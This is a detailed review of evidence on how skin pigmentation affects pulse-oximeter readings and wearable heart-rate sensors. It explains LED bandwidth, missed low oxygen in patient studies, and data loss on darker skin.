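Melanin that lets through 20% of the light at 650 nm and 30% at 670 nm changes the steady level to 100 + 150 = 250 and the pulse to 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8, which is 1.92% of the steady level. R falls to 0.96 and the reading rises to 86%, although the blood has not changed. These numbers exaggerate the contrast between the two wavelengths to keep the arithmetic simple, but the direction of the error is realistic.

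When blood is full of oxygen, each pulse removes nearly the same share of both wavelengths, so changing the mix makes little difference. The error therefore grows as oxygen falls. At any one oxygen level the error is an offset, but over a range of levels it also reduces gain, because the reading falls less than the oxygen does. Subtracting a person's healthy reading would leave most of the error.

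A laser emits almost a single wavelength. Melanin can dim that light but can hardly change its colour, so the cancellation should work.

*Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* (Pologe, You and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with a nail polish that, like melanin, absorbs shorter red wavelengths more strongly. The polish shifted the average wavelength of a red LED by about 7 nanometres. The researchers put a glass slide coated with the polish between an oximeter and an artificial finger with human blood pulsing through it. An LED oximeter read too high, and the error grew as oxygen levels fell, while a prototype with lasers showed no shift. This is a better test of the bandwidth explanation than the one with synthetic melanin, because the pulse came from blood.

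The team then lowered the blood oxygen of nine volunteers with dark skin and nine with light skin, and compared the devices' readings with arterial blood samples. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Device | Dark skin | Light skin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masimo Rad-97 (LED) | 3.07 | 2.27 | 0.80 |
| Medtronic PM1000N (LED) | 3.25 | 1.03 | 2.22 |
| Prototype (laser) | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.27 |

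The laser result is promising, but the study was small, and four of its five authors worked for the company that owns the prototype. The laser and LED devices also differed in finger placement and calibration, not only in light source. Even between the two LED devices, the difference between dark and light skin was nearly three times as large on the Medtronic as on the Masimo. Most of the Masimo's error was also present in people with light skin, so a difference in pigment cannot explain that part.

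Blaney and Fantini examined the same mechanism in a computer simulation. With LEDs, the correct calibration curve depended on the amount of melanin, and the error grew with the width of the LED's band. With ideal lasers there was no error. The laser result follows almost automatically from the set-up, since the model treats melanin as a filter on the surface and gives the laser no width. The LED result is more informative because it shows that a realistic band could produce an error in the direction seen in patients. Blaney and Fantini argue that any method that compares wavelengths through the skin could have a similar bias. That could include fNIRS, which the Tufts group used to train its robot arm, but Blaney and Fantini did not simulate an fNIRS device.

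### A model of missed low oxygen

In *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (*Journal of Biomedical Optics*, February 2026), Benner, Goel and Rea modelled how often an average error of only about one percentage point would lead to occult hypoxaemia, which is low oxygen in arterial blood that the oximeter shows as acceptable. They defined it as an arterial saturation (SaO2) below 88% with an oximeter reading (SpO2) of at least 92%.

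They took their error figures from a meta-analysis of patient studies by Parr and colleagues. Oximeters read 1.16 points too high on average for Black patients and 0.44 for White patients. The standard deviation of the errors was 4.48 for Black patients and 3.80 for White patients. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that a patient's true oxygen is below 88% is

1 − Φ((SpO2 − 88 − average error) / standard deviation)

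where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the value in brackets. At a reading of 94%, the value is (94 − 88 − 1.16) / 4.48 = 1.08 for a Black patient, which gives a 14% chance of low oxygen. For a White patient it is 1.46, which gives 7%.

Benner and colleagues repeated this for every reading from 92% to 100% and weighted the results by how often patients have each reading. The predicted risk of occult hypoxaemia was 5.4% for Black patients and 2.6% for White patients, a relative risk of 2.1.

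The wider scatter matters about as much as the higher average. At a reading of 94%, giving Black patients the same average error as White patients would lower their risk from 14% to about 11%, while giving them the same standard deviation instead would lower it to about 10%. Benner and colleagues suggest that melanin also adds to the scatter, because it is spread unevenly through the skin and a small movement of the sensor sends light through a different amount of it.

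The predicted relative risk of 2.1 is close to the 1.84 that Parr and colleagues found by pooling observed cases. This supports the bell-curve calculation, but it gives little evidence about whether melanin is the cause, because the calculation so far includes no optics.

Benner and colleagues used melanin levels to estimate the benefit of monochromatic light, meaning light of a single wavelength. They took average levels from a separate study of African and European skin, 40.1 and 19.9 micrograms per milligram, and matched these to the errors for Black and White patients. They then drew a straight line through the two points and extended it to zero melanin, where the average error would be −0.27 points and the standard deviation 3.1. If a monochromatic oximeter performed this well on everyone, White patients would also benefit because their skin contains melanin too. The risk would fall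 to 0.9% in both groups, a reduction of 83% for Black patients and 65% for White patients.

Both reductions are model results, and Benner and colleagues did not test a device. Their data cannot show whether error changes in proportion to melanin, because a straight line fits any two points. The method also attributes the whole difference between two racial groups to melanin, although illness, blood flow or care might explain part of it. It assumes the same average error at every reading, whereas the bandwidth explanation predicts a larger error when oxygen is low. The 83% is best read as a rough estimate of what lasers could achieve if melanin's effect on LED light were the only source of the error.

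### Other possible causes

Pigment may also change the paths that light takes through a finger. In *Exploring the bias*, Narayana Swamy, Liu and colleagues (2024) simulated these paths with a single wavelength for each colour, so bandwidth could not affect the results. Skin tone made no measurable difference when light passed right through the finger, but when the detector sat beside the lamp and collected reflected light, the oximeter would read too high for dark skin. At 90% saturation, going from light to dark skin cut the steady red signal by 81% and the pulsing red signal by 86%, so the two reductions no longer cancelled out. The effect faded as the lamp and detector moved further apart.

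This could matter for smartwatches, which use reflected light, but it would not explain errors in ordinary finger clips, which shine light through the finger. Yet Al-Halawani, Qassem and Kyriacou (2024), in *Monte Carlo simulation of the effect of melanin concentration on light–tissue interactions*, also simulated light passing through a finger, again without any bandwidth, and found a very large effect. By their curves, an R of 0.5 means a saturation of 96% in light skin but 85% in dark skin. Their predicted average error for dark skin was 9.3 points, nearly three times the 3.3 they calculated from patient data. Blaney and Fantini suggest that this result may come from modelling choices, such as letting blood in the veins pulse along with the arteries, or may be a separate effect that adds to the one from bandwidth. Until someone resolves the disagreement between the two simulations, neither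 is strong evidence about real finger clips.

Differences in how far each wavelength travels can also cause errors that have little to do with pigment. In *Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation Measured by Pulse Oximetry in Hypoxemia. Part 1*, an experimental oximeter that used two infrared wavelengths and no red light still read too high at low oxygen. Its formula assumed that both wavelengths travelled equally far.

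In *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of skin pigment from other differences between individuals by comparing dark and light patches on the same animal. They lowered the oxygen levels of two Hampshire pigs while sensors recorded from both kinds of skin. As oxygen fell, the red pulse changed less in dark skin, while the infrared pulse was largely unaffected. Differences in illness or medical care cannot explain this, though differences in blood supply between the patches might. The sensors used LEDs and reflected light, so the result fits both the bandwidth and the light-path explanations.

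A weak signal can shift the average reading as well as making it noisier. In *Scaling of Algorithmic Bias in Pulse Oximetry with Signal-to-Noise Ratio*, Cao, Mehta and colleagues consider a device that measures each pulse from its highest and lowest points. Noise pushes the highest point up and the lowest point down, so the pulse looks bigger than it is. If both colours are equally noisy relative to their pulses, most of this error cancels in R. Melanin dims red light more, so noise should usually inflate the red pulse more. By their formula, that would make R too large and the oxygen reading too low, the opposite of the usual error in patients. With their lasers, Pologe and colleagues did get slightly lower readings at low oxygen for people with dark skin than for people with light skin. They suggest that weak light may be the reason, but the difference may have been chance.

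Low blood flow, for example in cold hands, also shrinks the pulse. JournalFeed's *Pulse Oximetry’s Color Bias* summarises an experiment in which a Masimo device missed low oxygen in 30.2% of dark-skinned volunteers with low flow, against 7.9% for a Nellcor device. At higher flow, miss rates were similar across skin tones. Bandwidth alone would not predict that pattern. But Pologe and colleagues kept only readings with a reasonably strong pulse and still found a difference between skin tones with both LED devices, so low flow may worsen the error without being necessary for it.

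The choice of calibration volunteers determines whose readings are wrong. According to Benner and colleagues, about 85% of the volunteers usually have light skin, so the curve fits light skin best and gives readings that are too high for dark skin. A curve fitted mostly to people with dark skin would give readings that are too low for light skin. A more balanced group would spread the error differently, but one curve cannot be right for everyone if the same R corresponds to different oxygen levels in different people.

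Experiments that change one thing at a time, on people whose finger pigment researchers have measured, could separate the physical causes:

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| LED bandwidth | Replace the LEDs with lasers in the same clip and recalibrate | The difference between skin tones disappears |
| Light paths | With lasers, compare light through the finger with reflected light | A difference remains, mainly in reflected light |
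| Weak signal | Make the lamps brighter | The error changes as the signal gets stronger |
| Low blood flow | Cool and warm the hand | The difference grows when flow is low |

An experiment by Bierman and colleagues (2024), which Blaney and Fantini describe, comes closest to the first test. In 31 people, R differed between broad and monochromatic light sources, and the size of the difference depended on how much melanin a person had. Together with the nail-polish test, this makes bandwidth the best-supported cause so far, but it is still unknown how much of the error in patients it explains.

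## How often pulse oximeters miss low oxygen in people with darker skin

In patient studies that find a difference, oximeters usually read 0.5 to 2 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin at the same blood oxygen. Patients and hospital staff often act only when a reading falls to a set level, such as 94% or 92%. Many people with low oxygen have readings close to that level, so even this small difference can double or triple the number of cases that an oximeter misses.

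### Evidence from hospital records

Doctors noticed the problem soon after oximeters came into use. Tobin and Jubran (2022), in *Pulse oximetry, racial bias and statistical bias*, recall reporting in 1990 that oximetry was almost two and a half times less accurate in Black patients on ventilators. According to *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*, their early work also suggested that a reading of 92% reliably indicated enough oxygen in White patients, but that Black patients needed a reading of 95%.

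The current debate began in 2020 with a letter by Sjoding and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They searched hospital records for oximeter readings of 92% to 96% taken within ten minutes of an arterial blood sample. They counted a pair as occult hypoxaemia if the blood sample showed a saturation below 88%. At the University of Michigan Hospital, this happened in 88 of 749 pairs from Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 from White patients (3.6%). In intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the rates were 17.0% for Black patients and 6.2% for White patients.

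Sjoding and colleagues knew the patients' recorded race but not their skin tone, so they could not show that pigment caused the gap. The oximeter reading and the blood sample could also be up to ten minutes apart. If a patient's oxygen fell from 94% to 87% in that time, the pair would count as a miss even though the oximeter was right. This would inflate the miss rates for everyone, but it would create a gap between groups only if it affected them differently, for example if Black patients' oxygen changed faster or their two measurements were further apart.

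A difference in the delay between oximeter and blood measurements seems unlikely to explain the racial gap, at least in children. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* covers 9,023 pairs of measurements from 1,061 patients. The median delay was four minutes for both races, yet the rate of occult hypoxaemia (low oxygen that the oximeter missed) was 9.6% for Black children and 5.8% for White children.

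Hendrickson, Bickler and colleagues, in *Prospective Clinical Study of Pulse Oximeter Errors in Hospitalized Patients*, list a further weakness of the 2020 study, which concerns the blood test. A little of everyone's haemoglobin can't carry oxygen because it is carrying carbon monoxide or has changed chemically. "Functional" saturation leaves this part out of the total, and "fractional" saturation includes it. If 2% of the haemoglobin is out of use, a functional saturation of 89% is a fractional saturation of about 87%, and only a study that uses the fractional figure would count this patient as a case of low oxygen. The choice of measure affects all groups, so it could raise the rates without explaining why they differ by race. Sjoding and colleagues also got similar results when they left out patients with high carbon monoxide levels.

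The largest recent analysis, a November 2026 conference abstract by Jang and Suh titled *Pulse Oximetry Measurement Error, Occult Hypoxemia, and Organ Dysfunction*, found a smaller gap. Across 45,519 intensive care admissions, occult hypoxaemia occurred in 3.6% of Black patients and 2.4% of White patients. These rates are lower than those Sjoding and colleagues found, partly because Sjoding and colleagues included only readings of 92% to 96%, and higher readings are less likely to hide low oxygen. After Jang and Suh adjusted for age, illness and several blood measurements, the relative risk for Black patients fell from 1.5 to 1.25. Some of the gap in hospital records may therefore come from differences in the patients' condition.

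The meta-analysis *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* concludes that Asian, Latino and Indigenous patients probably have occult hypoxaemia more often than White patients but less often than Black patients.

Checking an oximeter once against a blood sample does not solve the problem. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* reports that when a patient's reading had recently agreed well with a blood sample, a later normal reading was unlikely to hide a saturation below 88% in White patients but was less reassuring in Black patients. The error in Black patients was therefore not a constant offset, which one blood sample would have been enough to correct.

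### EXAKT: five home oximeters

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the National Health Service in England gave people fingertip oximeters to use at home. It advised them to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or lower and to go to an emergency department at 92% or lower. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) reports the EXAKT study, which tested five of these models.

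The team tested the oximeters in hospital because it needed arterial blood samples. The 903 participants were adults on ventilators in 24 intensive care units, and the team deliberately recruited more people with dark skin than a random sample would contain. Before taking a routine blood sample, staff put two of the oximeters on fingers of the same hand, recorded the readings once they settled, and then immediately drew the blood. A laboratory analyser measured the blood's functional saturation, and the team measured skin colour (ITA) on the back of the hand. The study produced 11,018 pairs of readings from 5,656 blood samples.

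Martin and colleagues compared a patient with an ITA of −44°, typical of their dark group, with a patient at 46°, typical of their light group. At the same SaO2, the oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 points higher for the patient with dark skin, depending on the model.

The difference in missed cases was much larger. For blood samples with an SaO2 of 92% or lower, the team estimated how often the oximeter still read above 94%, which someone at home would take to mean they didn't need help. Across the five models, the rate ranged from 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin and from 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin. The same model had the highest rate for both groups, and a person with dark skin and low oxygen who used it was more likely than not to get a reassuring reading.

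False alarms, however, were less common in people with dark skin. All five models tended to read too high at low oxygen and too low at high oxygen, and dark skin raised the reading in both cases. At high oxygen, this could make the reading more accurate. Martin and colleagues therefore argue that it is too simple to say oximeters work worse on dark skin.

Yet the oximeters also tended to be worse at telling low from normal oxygen as skin got darker, even when the team considered all possible thresholds together. Greater noise or lower gain could cause this, but a constant offset would not, because moving the threshold by the same amount would cancel it.

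These percentages can't be compared with the ones from 2020, because EXAKT's are shares of the samples with low oxygen, while those of Sjoding and colleagues are shares of the readings that looked acceptable. Suppose 100 of 1,000 samples show low oxygen, and the oximeter misses 25 of them and gives no false alarms. It then gives 925 acceptable readings. The 25 misses are 25% of the low-oxygen samples but only 2.7% of the acceptable readings.

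Only 95 of the blood samples in EXAKT had a saturation below 88%, so its estimates of occult hypoxaemia are imprecise, though they also tended to be higher for people with darker skin. Very ill patients often have poor blood flow in their fingers, which can make the effect of skin tone larger, so the gap between skin tones may be smaller among people at home. The study did not test the more expensive oximeters that hospitals use.

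### How one point can double the misses

Suppose two patients, one with light skin and one with dark skin, use the same model of oximeter. Each patient's SaO2 is 91% during one measurement in five and 97% during the rest. They should get help when the reading is 94% or lower.

For the patient with light skin, the readings average 91.5% when the true value is 91%, and 95.5% when it is 97%. For the patient with dark skin, they average one point higher in both cases. Both patients' readings follow a bell curve around these averages, with a standard deviation of 2 points.

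When the first patient's oxygen is low, a reading exceeds 94% only if it is more than 2.5 points, or 1.25 standard deviations, above its average. On a bell curve, about 11% of readings are that high. For the second patient, a reading needs to be only 1.5 points, or 0.75 standard deviations, above its average, and about 23% of readings are. The one-point difference more than doubles the misses because many more readings lie just below the threshold than far above it.

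| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen, but reading above 94% (missed) | 11% | 23% |
| Normal oxygen, but reading 94% or lower (false alarm) | 23% | 11% |
| Average error over all readings | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Root-mean-square error over all readings | 2.4 | 2.2 |

This oximeter scores better on dark skin by both of the usual accuracy measures. The average error for the patient with dark skin is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.1, because a few readings that are too high offset many that are slightly too low. The root-mean-square error gives most weight to the normal readings, where the extra point improves accuracy.

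The root-mean-square error is not very sensitive to a small offset, even when all the errors are in one direction. If an oximeter's errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 2 points, adding a one-point offset raises the figure only from 2 to √(2² + 1²), about 2.2. In EXAKT, most of the root-mean-square error came from noise, and the figure showed no consistent pattern across skin tones.

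The difference in miss rates between skin tones also depends on whether the oximeter tends to read high or low. If the model in the example read two points lower for everybody, it would miss 1.2% of low readings in light skin and 4.0% in dark skin, a larger ratio than before but a gap of less than three percentage points. If it read two points higher for everybody, it would miss 40% and 60%, a much smaller ratio but a gap of 20 points. EXAKT shows the same pattern. Of its five models, the one with the widest gap, 62.2% against 26.9%, had the lowest ratio, 2.3, compared with a high of 7.1.

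The ratio also depends on the reading. In the model by Benner and colleagues, Black patients are about 1.5 times as likely as White patients to have occult hypoxaemia at a reading of 92% and about 6.6 times as likely at 100%, although the absolute risk is far lower at 100%.

For these reasons, limiting the difference in average error does not guarantee a small difference in missed cases. Martin and colleagues point out that the FDA's draft guidance would accept a difference of 1.5 points across 100° of ITA in the oxygen range they studied. That is about as large as the biggest difference in EXAKT.

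Sleep clinics often count a pause in breathing only if the oxygen reading drops by a set amount. An oximeter with low gain understates the drop and can miss pauses, though a constant offset has no effect. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, who identified breathing events from airflow and then checked which ones also met the oxygen rule. The rule picked up roughly 20% fewer of the events in Black participants than in White ones. Low gain in dark skin could produce this result, and the optics of LED oximeters would predict it. But the actual drops in oxygen may also have differed between the groups, for example if one group's breathing pauses were shorter.

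### EquiOx: readings that were too low for everyone

The EquiOx study in San Francisco at first seems to contradict the earlier results, because its oximeters read too low in every skin-tone group, by a median of 1.7 points overall. To avoid the weaknesses of studies based on medical records, staff watched the oximeter while they took the blood sample, the laboratory measured functional saturation, and the team recorded skin tone with an instrument as well as by eye. The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) reports 1,760 observations on 631 intensive care patients.

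The oximeters underestimated oxygen saturation by less in patients with dark skin. After adjustment, the difference between dark and light skin was 0.5 points. The difference by race was larger. Healio's *Accurate pulse oximetry ‘challenging’ in critically ill patients; skin pigmentation a factor* (2025) gives an average error of −2.4 points for White patients and a one-point difference between White and Black patients. Carolyn Hendrickson, who led the study, told reporters that readings below the true value protect patients against missed hypoxaemia, and that patients with dark skin had less of this protection.

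About 20% of the readings were too high. These were more common in patients with dark skin, low oxygen, a low body temperature or weak blood flow at the sensor. Healio reports that the oximeters were especially poor at detecting low oxygen in patients with dark skin. The share of readings that were too high is only indirect evidence for this, because it can include harmless errors, such as a reading of 99% in a patient whose oxygen level is 98%.

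Differences in oxygen range probably explain most of the apparent conflict with EXAKT. The median saturation in EquiOx was 98%, and at that level the EXAKT oximeters also read too low, with dark skin reducing the error. Part of this may be because an oximeter cannot show more than 100%, so at a true value of 98% it can read at most two points too high but many points too low. Hendrickson suggests that the differences between skin tones are probably larger at lower saturations, and in the American College of Cardiology's *EquiOx* she calls for more observations at those levels.

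Half of the errors were between −2.8 and −0.5 points. If the errors followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 1.7 and their root-mean-square error about 2.4. The actual root-mean-square error was 3.9, so a minority of readings must have been very inaccurate. If some of those were far too high, oximeters could miss low oxygen more often than a bell curve would predict.

### Children at Vanderbilt

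Starnes, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *Pulse Oximetry and Skin Tone in Children (POSTer-Child)*, found a larger difference in average readings. They enrolled 320 patients under 21 who were having a thin tube passed into the heart, which gave access to arterial blood. They measured skin tone with an instrument and recorded readings from two hospital oximeters, a Nellcor and a Masimo, at exactly the time of each blood sample.

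| | Nellcor, lightest skin | Nellcor, darkest skin | Masimo, lightest skin | Masimo, darkest skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (points) | 0.9 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Standard deviation | 2.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Root-mean-square error | 2.6 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| SaO2 below 88% among readings of 92% or more | 0 of 81 | 4 of 56 | 3 of 88 | 5 of 60 |

The readings were higher and noisier in the children with the darkest skin, each of which makes misses more likely. The average errors are good evidence of a gap, but the miss rates are uncertain because they depend on few cases. The "darkest" group included everyone with an ITA below 10°, so it covered brown as well as dark skin. If the error grows with pigment, the gap for the darkest children may be wider than the table shows.

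Unlike in EXAKT, the root-mean-square error in this study showed the difference. One reason is the extra noise, and another may be that Starnes and colleagues used a blood test of fractional saturation. In EXAKT's adults, a little under 2% of the haemoglobin was typically unable to carry oxygen. If the same was true of the children, the choice of blood test would add almost two points to every average error in the table. The differences between the groups would remain, but nearly all the average errors would be positive, so a further upward shift could no longer cancel a negative error.

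### Studies that found little or no difference

The review *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation* covers 18 studies that tested oximeters on patients during treatment, and nine reported no inaccuracy related to skin tone. The largest of the nine had 400 participants, but only one was in its dark category, so in practice it compared light skin with medium. Another, with 295 emergency patients, found no difference in average error or scatter between skin-tone groups. However, its researchers noted that the oximeter worked poorly more often on darker skin because the signal was unstable, a problem that can be missed when only accuracy is measured.

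*Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit* (Barros, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2026) covers tests of three oximeters on 100 patients in Brazil with a wide range of skin tones, and reports no evidence of an effect of skin tone. For two of the oximeters, however, readings were an estimated 2 points higher at an ITA of −50° than at 50°, a larger difference than EXAKT found. The uncertainty ranged from about 5 points higher to 1 point lower, so the difference could be due to chance. Only ten patients had dark skin on the back of the hand. When skin colour was measured at the fingertip instead, all three oximeters had lower estimated readings on darker skin, but these differences could also be due to chance. The results are compatible with no effect and also with one as large as EXAKT's.

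Barros and colleagues found a clear effect of age. The oximeters' overestimate grew by 0.05 to 0.06 points per year, so a 70-year-old's reading would be 2.0 to 2.4 points higher than a 30-year-old's at the same oxygen level. That is larger than the usual difference between skin tones, and researchers could confuse the two effects if their dark-skinned and light-skinned patients differ in age. The overestimate also grew as oxygen fell, as in EXAKT.

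*The Agreement Between Pulse Oximetry and Measured Arterial Oxygen Saturations* reports almost no difference by race in oximeter error among 368 patients, mostly young children, whose hearts had only one working pumping chamber. On average, the oximeters read 5.2 points too high for Black patients and 5.0 points too high for White patients. Only 38 of the patients were Black, and individual errors ranged from about 20 points too high to more than 10 too low, so a one-point gap between the groups would be hard to detect.

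Results for Masimo's oximeters conflict the most. In *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, Barker and Wilson (2022) lowered the oxygen levels of 75 healthy volunteers and found average errors of −0.20 percentage points for Black participants and −0.05 for White ones. Both men were senior executives at Masimo, which says it calibrated the device on nearly equal numbers of people with dark and light skin. *Masimo pulse oximetry found accurate across all skin tones* (Shryock, 2025) reports the company's announcement that a feasibility study of 50 intensive care patients found no occult hypoxaemia. This is weak evidence because, if 4% of such patients had occult hypoxaemia, a sample of 50 would still include no cases about one time in eight.

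In the Vanderbilt children, by contrast, the Masimo device read 2.3 points higher on the darkest skin than on the lightest. Blood flow could explain part of the disagreement. Healthy volunteers in a laboratory usually have a strong pulse in their fingers, while Hendrickson and colleagues found a weak signal in most of their observations of hospital patients. In the low-flow experiment that JournalFeed summarised, a Masimo device missed far more cases than a Nellcor in dark-skinned volunteers, which fits this explanation. A device can therefore perform almost equally on light and dark skin in healthy volunteers and still miss more cases in dark-skinned patients with poor blood flow to their fingers.

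## Noise in pulse readings from wrists and cameras

Pulse oximeters tend to read too high on dark skin. For smartwatches and cameras that measure heart rate, the more likely problem is noise. A single reading may be far off even if the average over several minutes is right. Tests of whether skin tone makes this worse have given mixed results, partly because heart rate is the easiest thing to extract from a noisy pulse signal. Systems that infer stress and emotion often use finer details of the pulse, which noise obscures more easily.

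### A weak pulse over constant noise

Suppose each heartbeat changes the light at a watch's detector by 10 units, and the electronics add random noise with a standard deviation of 2. The signal-to-noise ratio is 10 / 2 = 5, and every beat is easy to see. If melanin lets through only 20% of the light, the pulse shrinks to 2 units but the noise stays at 2. The ratio falls to 1, which is too low to measure the size of a single beat reliably. Averaging 100 beats reduces the noise to 0.2, so the average is accurate to about 10%.

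Engineers usually give the ratio in decibels, as 20 × log₁₀(ratio). A ratio of 5 is 14 decibels, a ratio of 1 is 0, and a negative figure means the pulse is smaller than the noise.

Most wearables use green light, at about 530 nanometres. According to *The Importance of Data Quality Control in Using Fitbit Device Data*, green can give more accurate heart rates than red when the wearer is moving, but melanin absorbs more of it. In *Robust Prediction of Cardiorespiratory Signals from a Multimodal Physiological System*, which describes a sensor worn on the upper arm, green light gave the most accurate heart rates of any non-ECG signal on light and medium skin and the least accurate on dark skin. (An ECG, or electrocardiogram, records the heartbeat electrically.)

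A watch can partly compensate by brightening its lamp. *Investigating sources of inaccuracy in wearable optical heart rate sensors* (Bent, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) quotes Garmin telling customers that its sensor "may have to work harder" on dark skin, which can use slightly more battery power. In the example, a lamp five times as bright would restore the 10-unit pulse.

A brighter lamp increases both the pulse signal and the steady light, so it helps less when the pulse is small compared with the steady light. *Monte Carlo analysis of optical heart rate sensors in commercial wearables* (2021), by Ajmal and colleagues, simulated the pulse signal in three watches, with body mass index (BMI) from 20 to 45 and all six Fitzpatrick skin types. In the worst case, the Fitbit Versa 2 lost 61% of its signal, the Polar M600 33% and the Apple Watch Series 5 32%. *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy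 in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones* (2026), by Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues, reports that skin type alone accounted for a loss of up to 15% in these simulations, and obesity for more than 60%.

The simulations show a much larger effect for body fat than for pigment, partly because they measured the pulsing light divided by the steady light, which cancels much of melanin's dimming, as it does in an oximeter. The 15% is therefore a fair estimate for a watch with lamp power to spare, but too low for one whose lamp is already at full brightness.

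### Heart rate at the wrist

Software can find a heart rate in a poor signal because it searches several seconds of data for a rhythm. The height of each wave matters little as long as the rhythm is detectable.

A review by Koerber and colleagues covered ten studies with 469 participants. Four studies found lower accuracy on darker skin, four found no difference and two had mixed results. The American College of Cardiology's *How Accurate Is Smartwatch Heart-Data?* (2022) notes that the studies were few and varied in their participants, devices and outcomes. Counting studies this way also gives one that was too small to detect a gap the same weight as one that ruled it out.

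Bent and colleagues compared six devices with an ECG in 53 people, including ten with Fitzpatrick type VI, the darkest skin type. At rest, the average error was 10.6 beats per minute for type VI and 8.6 for type V, but the team found no significant overall effect of skin tone. Errors were 30% larger during walking. The choice of device mattered more. At rest, the Apple Watch 4 was off by 4.4 beats per minute on average and the Biovotion Everion armband by 16.5. The effect of skin tone differed between devices, which the team traced mainly to the Biovotion.

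This study could easily have missed a moderate difference between skin types. The team calculated that 48 people would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.3 across the six types, but the paper gives the significance threshold for this calculation as 0.5 instead of the usual 0.05. At 0.05, the standard formula gives only about a one-in-four chance with 48 people. The 0.5 may be a misprint, but the sample size fits it much better than 0.05. The main analysis used many readings from each person, so the study's actual chance of detecting a difference may have been higher.

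Colvonen (2021), in *Response To*, objected that the study included too few people with the darkest skin, and that type VI covers such a wide range of tones that averaging could hide a problem at the dark end. In their *Reply*, Bent and colleagues agreed that a study can never prove the absence of a difference. They also disclosed that their colour-measuring instrument found no significant difference between types I and VI, so they could not use it to check their visual ratings.

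*Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones* (Hung, Serwa and colleagues, 2025) found a large gap, but only during exercise. The 25 participants, four of them with type VI skin, pedalled a reclining exercise bike with their arms relaxed. They wore a Fitbit Charge 5 and a chest strap that detects the heartbeat electrically. The table shows the Fitbit's average error in beats per minute.

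| Skin type | At rest | Light exercise | Moderate exercise | Hard exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I–II (8 people) | 2.3 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| III–IV (8 people) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 14.9 |
| V–VI (9 people) | 3.0 | 6.7 | 14.6 | 16.5 |

In hard exercise, the errors for types V and VI had a standard deviation of 26.5, much larger than their average, so some readings must have been very wrong while many others were fairly accurate. There were only 26 of these readings, so one or two people whose watches failed could have produced much of the gap. The groups also differed in sex and in average BMI, which was higher for types V and VI. All eight people with types I and II were women, compared with three of the nine with types V and VI.

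Later studies with other devices did not find that errors generally grew with effort. Kostrna and colleagues tested four watches on 58 Hispanic adults, also on a reclining bike, and percentage errors fell slightly as heart rate rose. The average error was 4.5% for skin type V and just under 3% for types III and IV, a difference of about two beats per minute at a heart rate of 140. Only four participants had type V and none had type VI, so the study provides little evidence about dark skin.

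Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality*, used an instrument to measure the skin colour of 28 people where they wore the sensors. Ten had an average ITA below 10°, and the darkest reading was −63°. Skin tone had no detectable effect on the error of an Apple Watch Series 8 or a Garmin vivosmart 5. The error of a SlateSafety armband was about one beat per minute larger on the darkest skin than on the lightest.

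This null result is more informative than the one from 2020. The differences between the Apple Watch and the chest strap had a standard deviation of only 1.1 beats per minute, so the team would almost certainly have noticed a gap of five or ten beats. But the result applies only to cycling, which involves little arm movement, and to the readings the team kept.

### When noisy readings disappear

Before testing accuracy, Mulholland and colleagues removed outliers, readings whose errors were far larger than usual. These made up only 1% to 3% of the data, but 56% to 62% of them came from people with an ITA below 10°, who were 36% of the participants. Removing these readings would make any gap in accuracy look smaller.

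The armband also lost 20% of its data for no apparent reason, and 85% of the missing data came from the ten people with darker skin. Because everyone followed the same schedule, the armband lost nearly half of their data and about 5% of everyone else's. A few complete failures could explain the difference, but the accuracy figures alone would not show it.

A watch can also give an accurate reading and label it unreliable. Watches that run Google's WearOS attach a confidence score of up to 3 to each heart rate reading. Ray, Liaqat and colleagues (2021), in *Skin tone, Confidence, and Data Quality of Heart Rate Sensing*, tested seven of these watches on 18 people sitting still. They found no substantial difference in error between skin tones. Yet four of the watches gave at most about half as many top-confidence readings for type VI skin as for lighter skin. When readings from these four watches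 were within two beats of the truth, most scored 3 for types I to V but 2 for type VI.

Only two participants had type VI, and because some data were lost, the type VI results for two of the four watches come from one person each. The results show that such a failure can happen, but the sample is too small to show how common it is. A developer who kept only top-confidence readings would lose accurate data from these people. Accepting lower-confidence readings might not solve the problem, because many of them would probably be wrong outside a quiet laboratory. Three of the watches also sometimes reported a heart rate with top confidence when nobody was wearing them.

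The table puts the wrist studies together.

| Study | People tested | People with the darkest skin | Heart-rate error on darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bent and colleagues | 53 | 10 with type VI | No significant overall difference |
| Ray and colleagues | 18 | 2 with type VI | Similar, but fewer top-confidence readings |
| Hung and colleagues | 25 | 4 with type VI | Much larger in moderate and hard exercise |
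| Mulholland and colleagues | 28 | 10 with ITA below 10° | About one beat larger for one of three devices |
| Kostrna and colleagues | 58 | 4 with type V, none with VI | About 1.6 percentage points larger |

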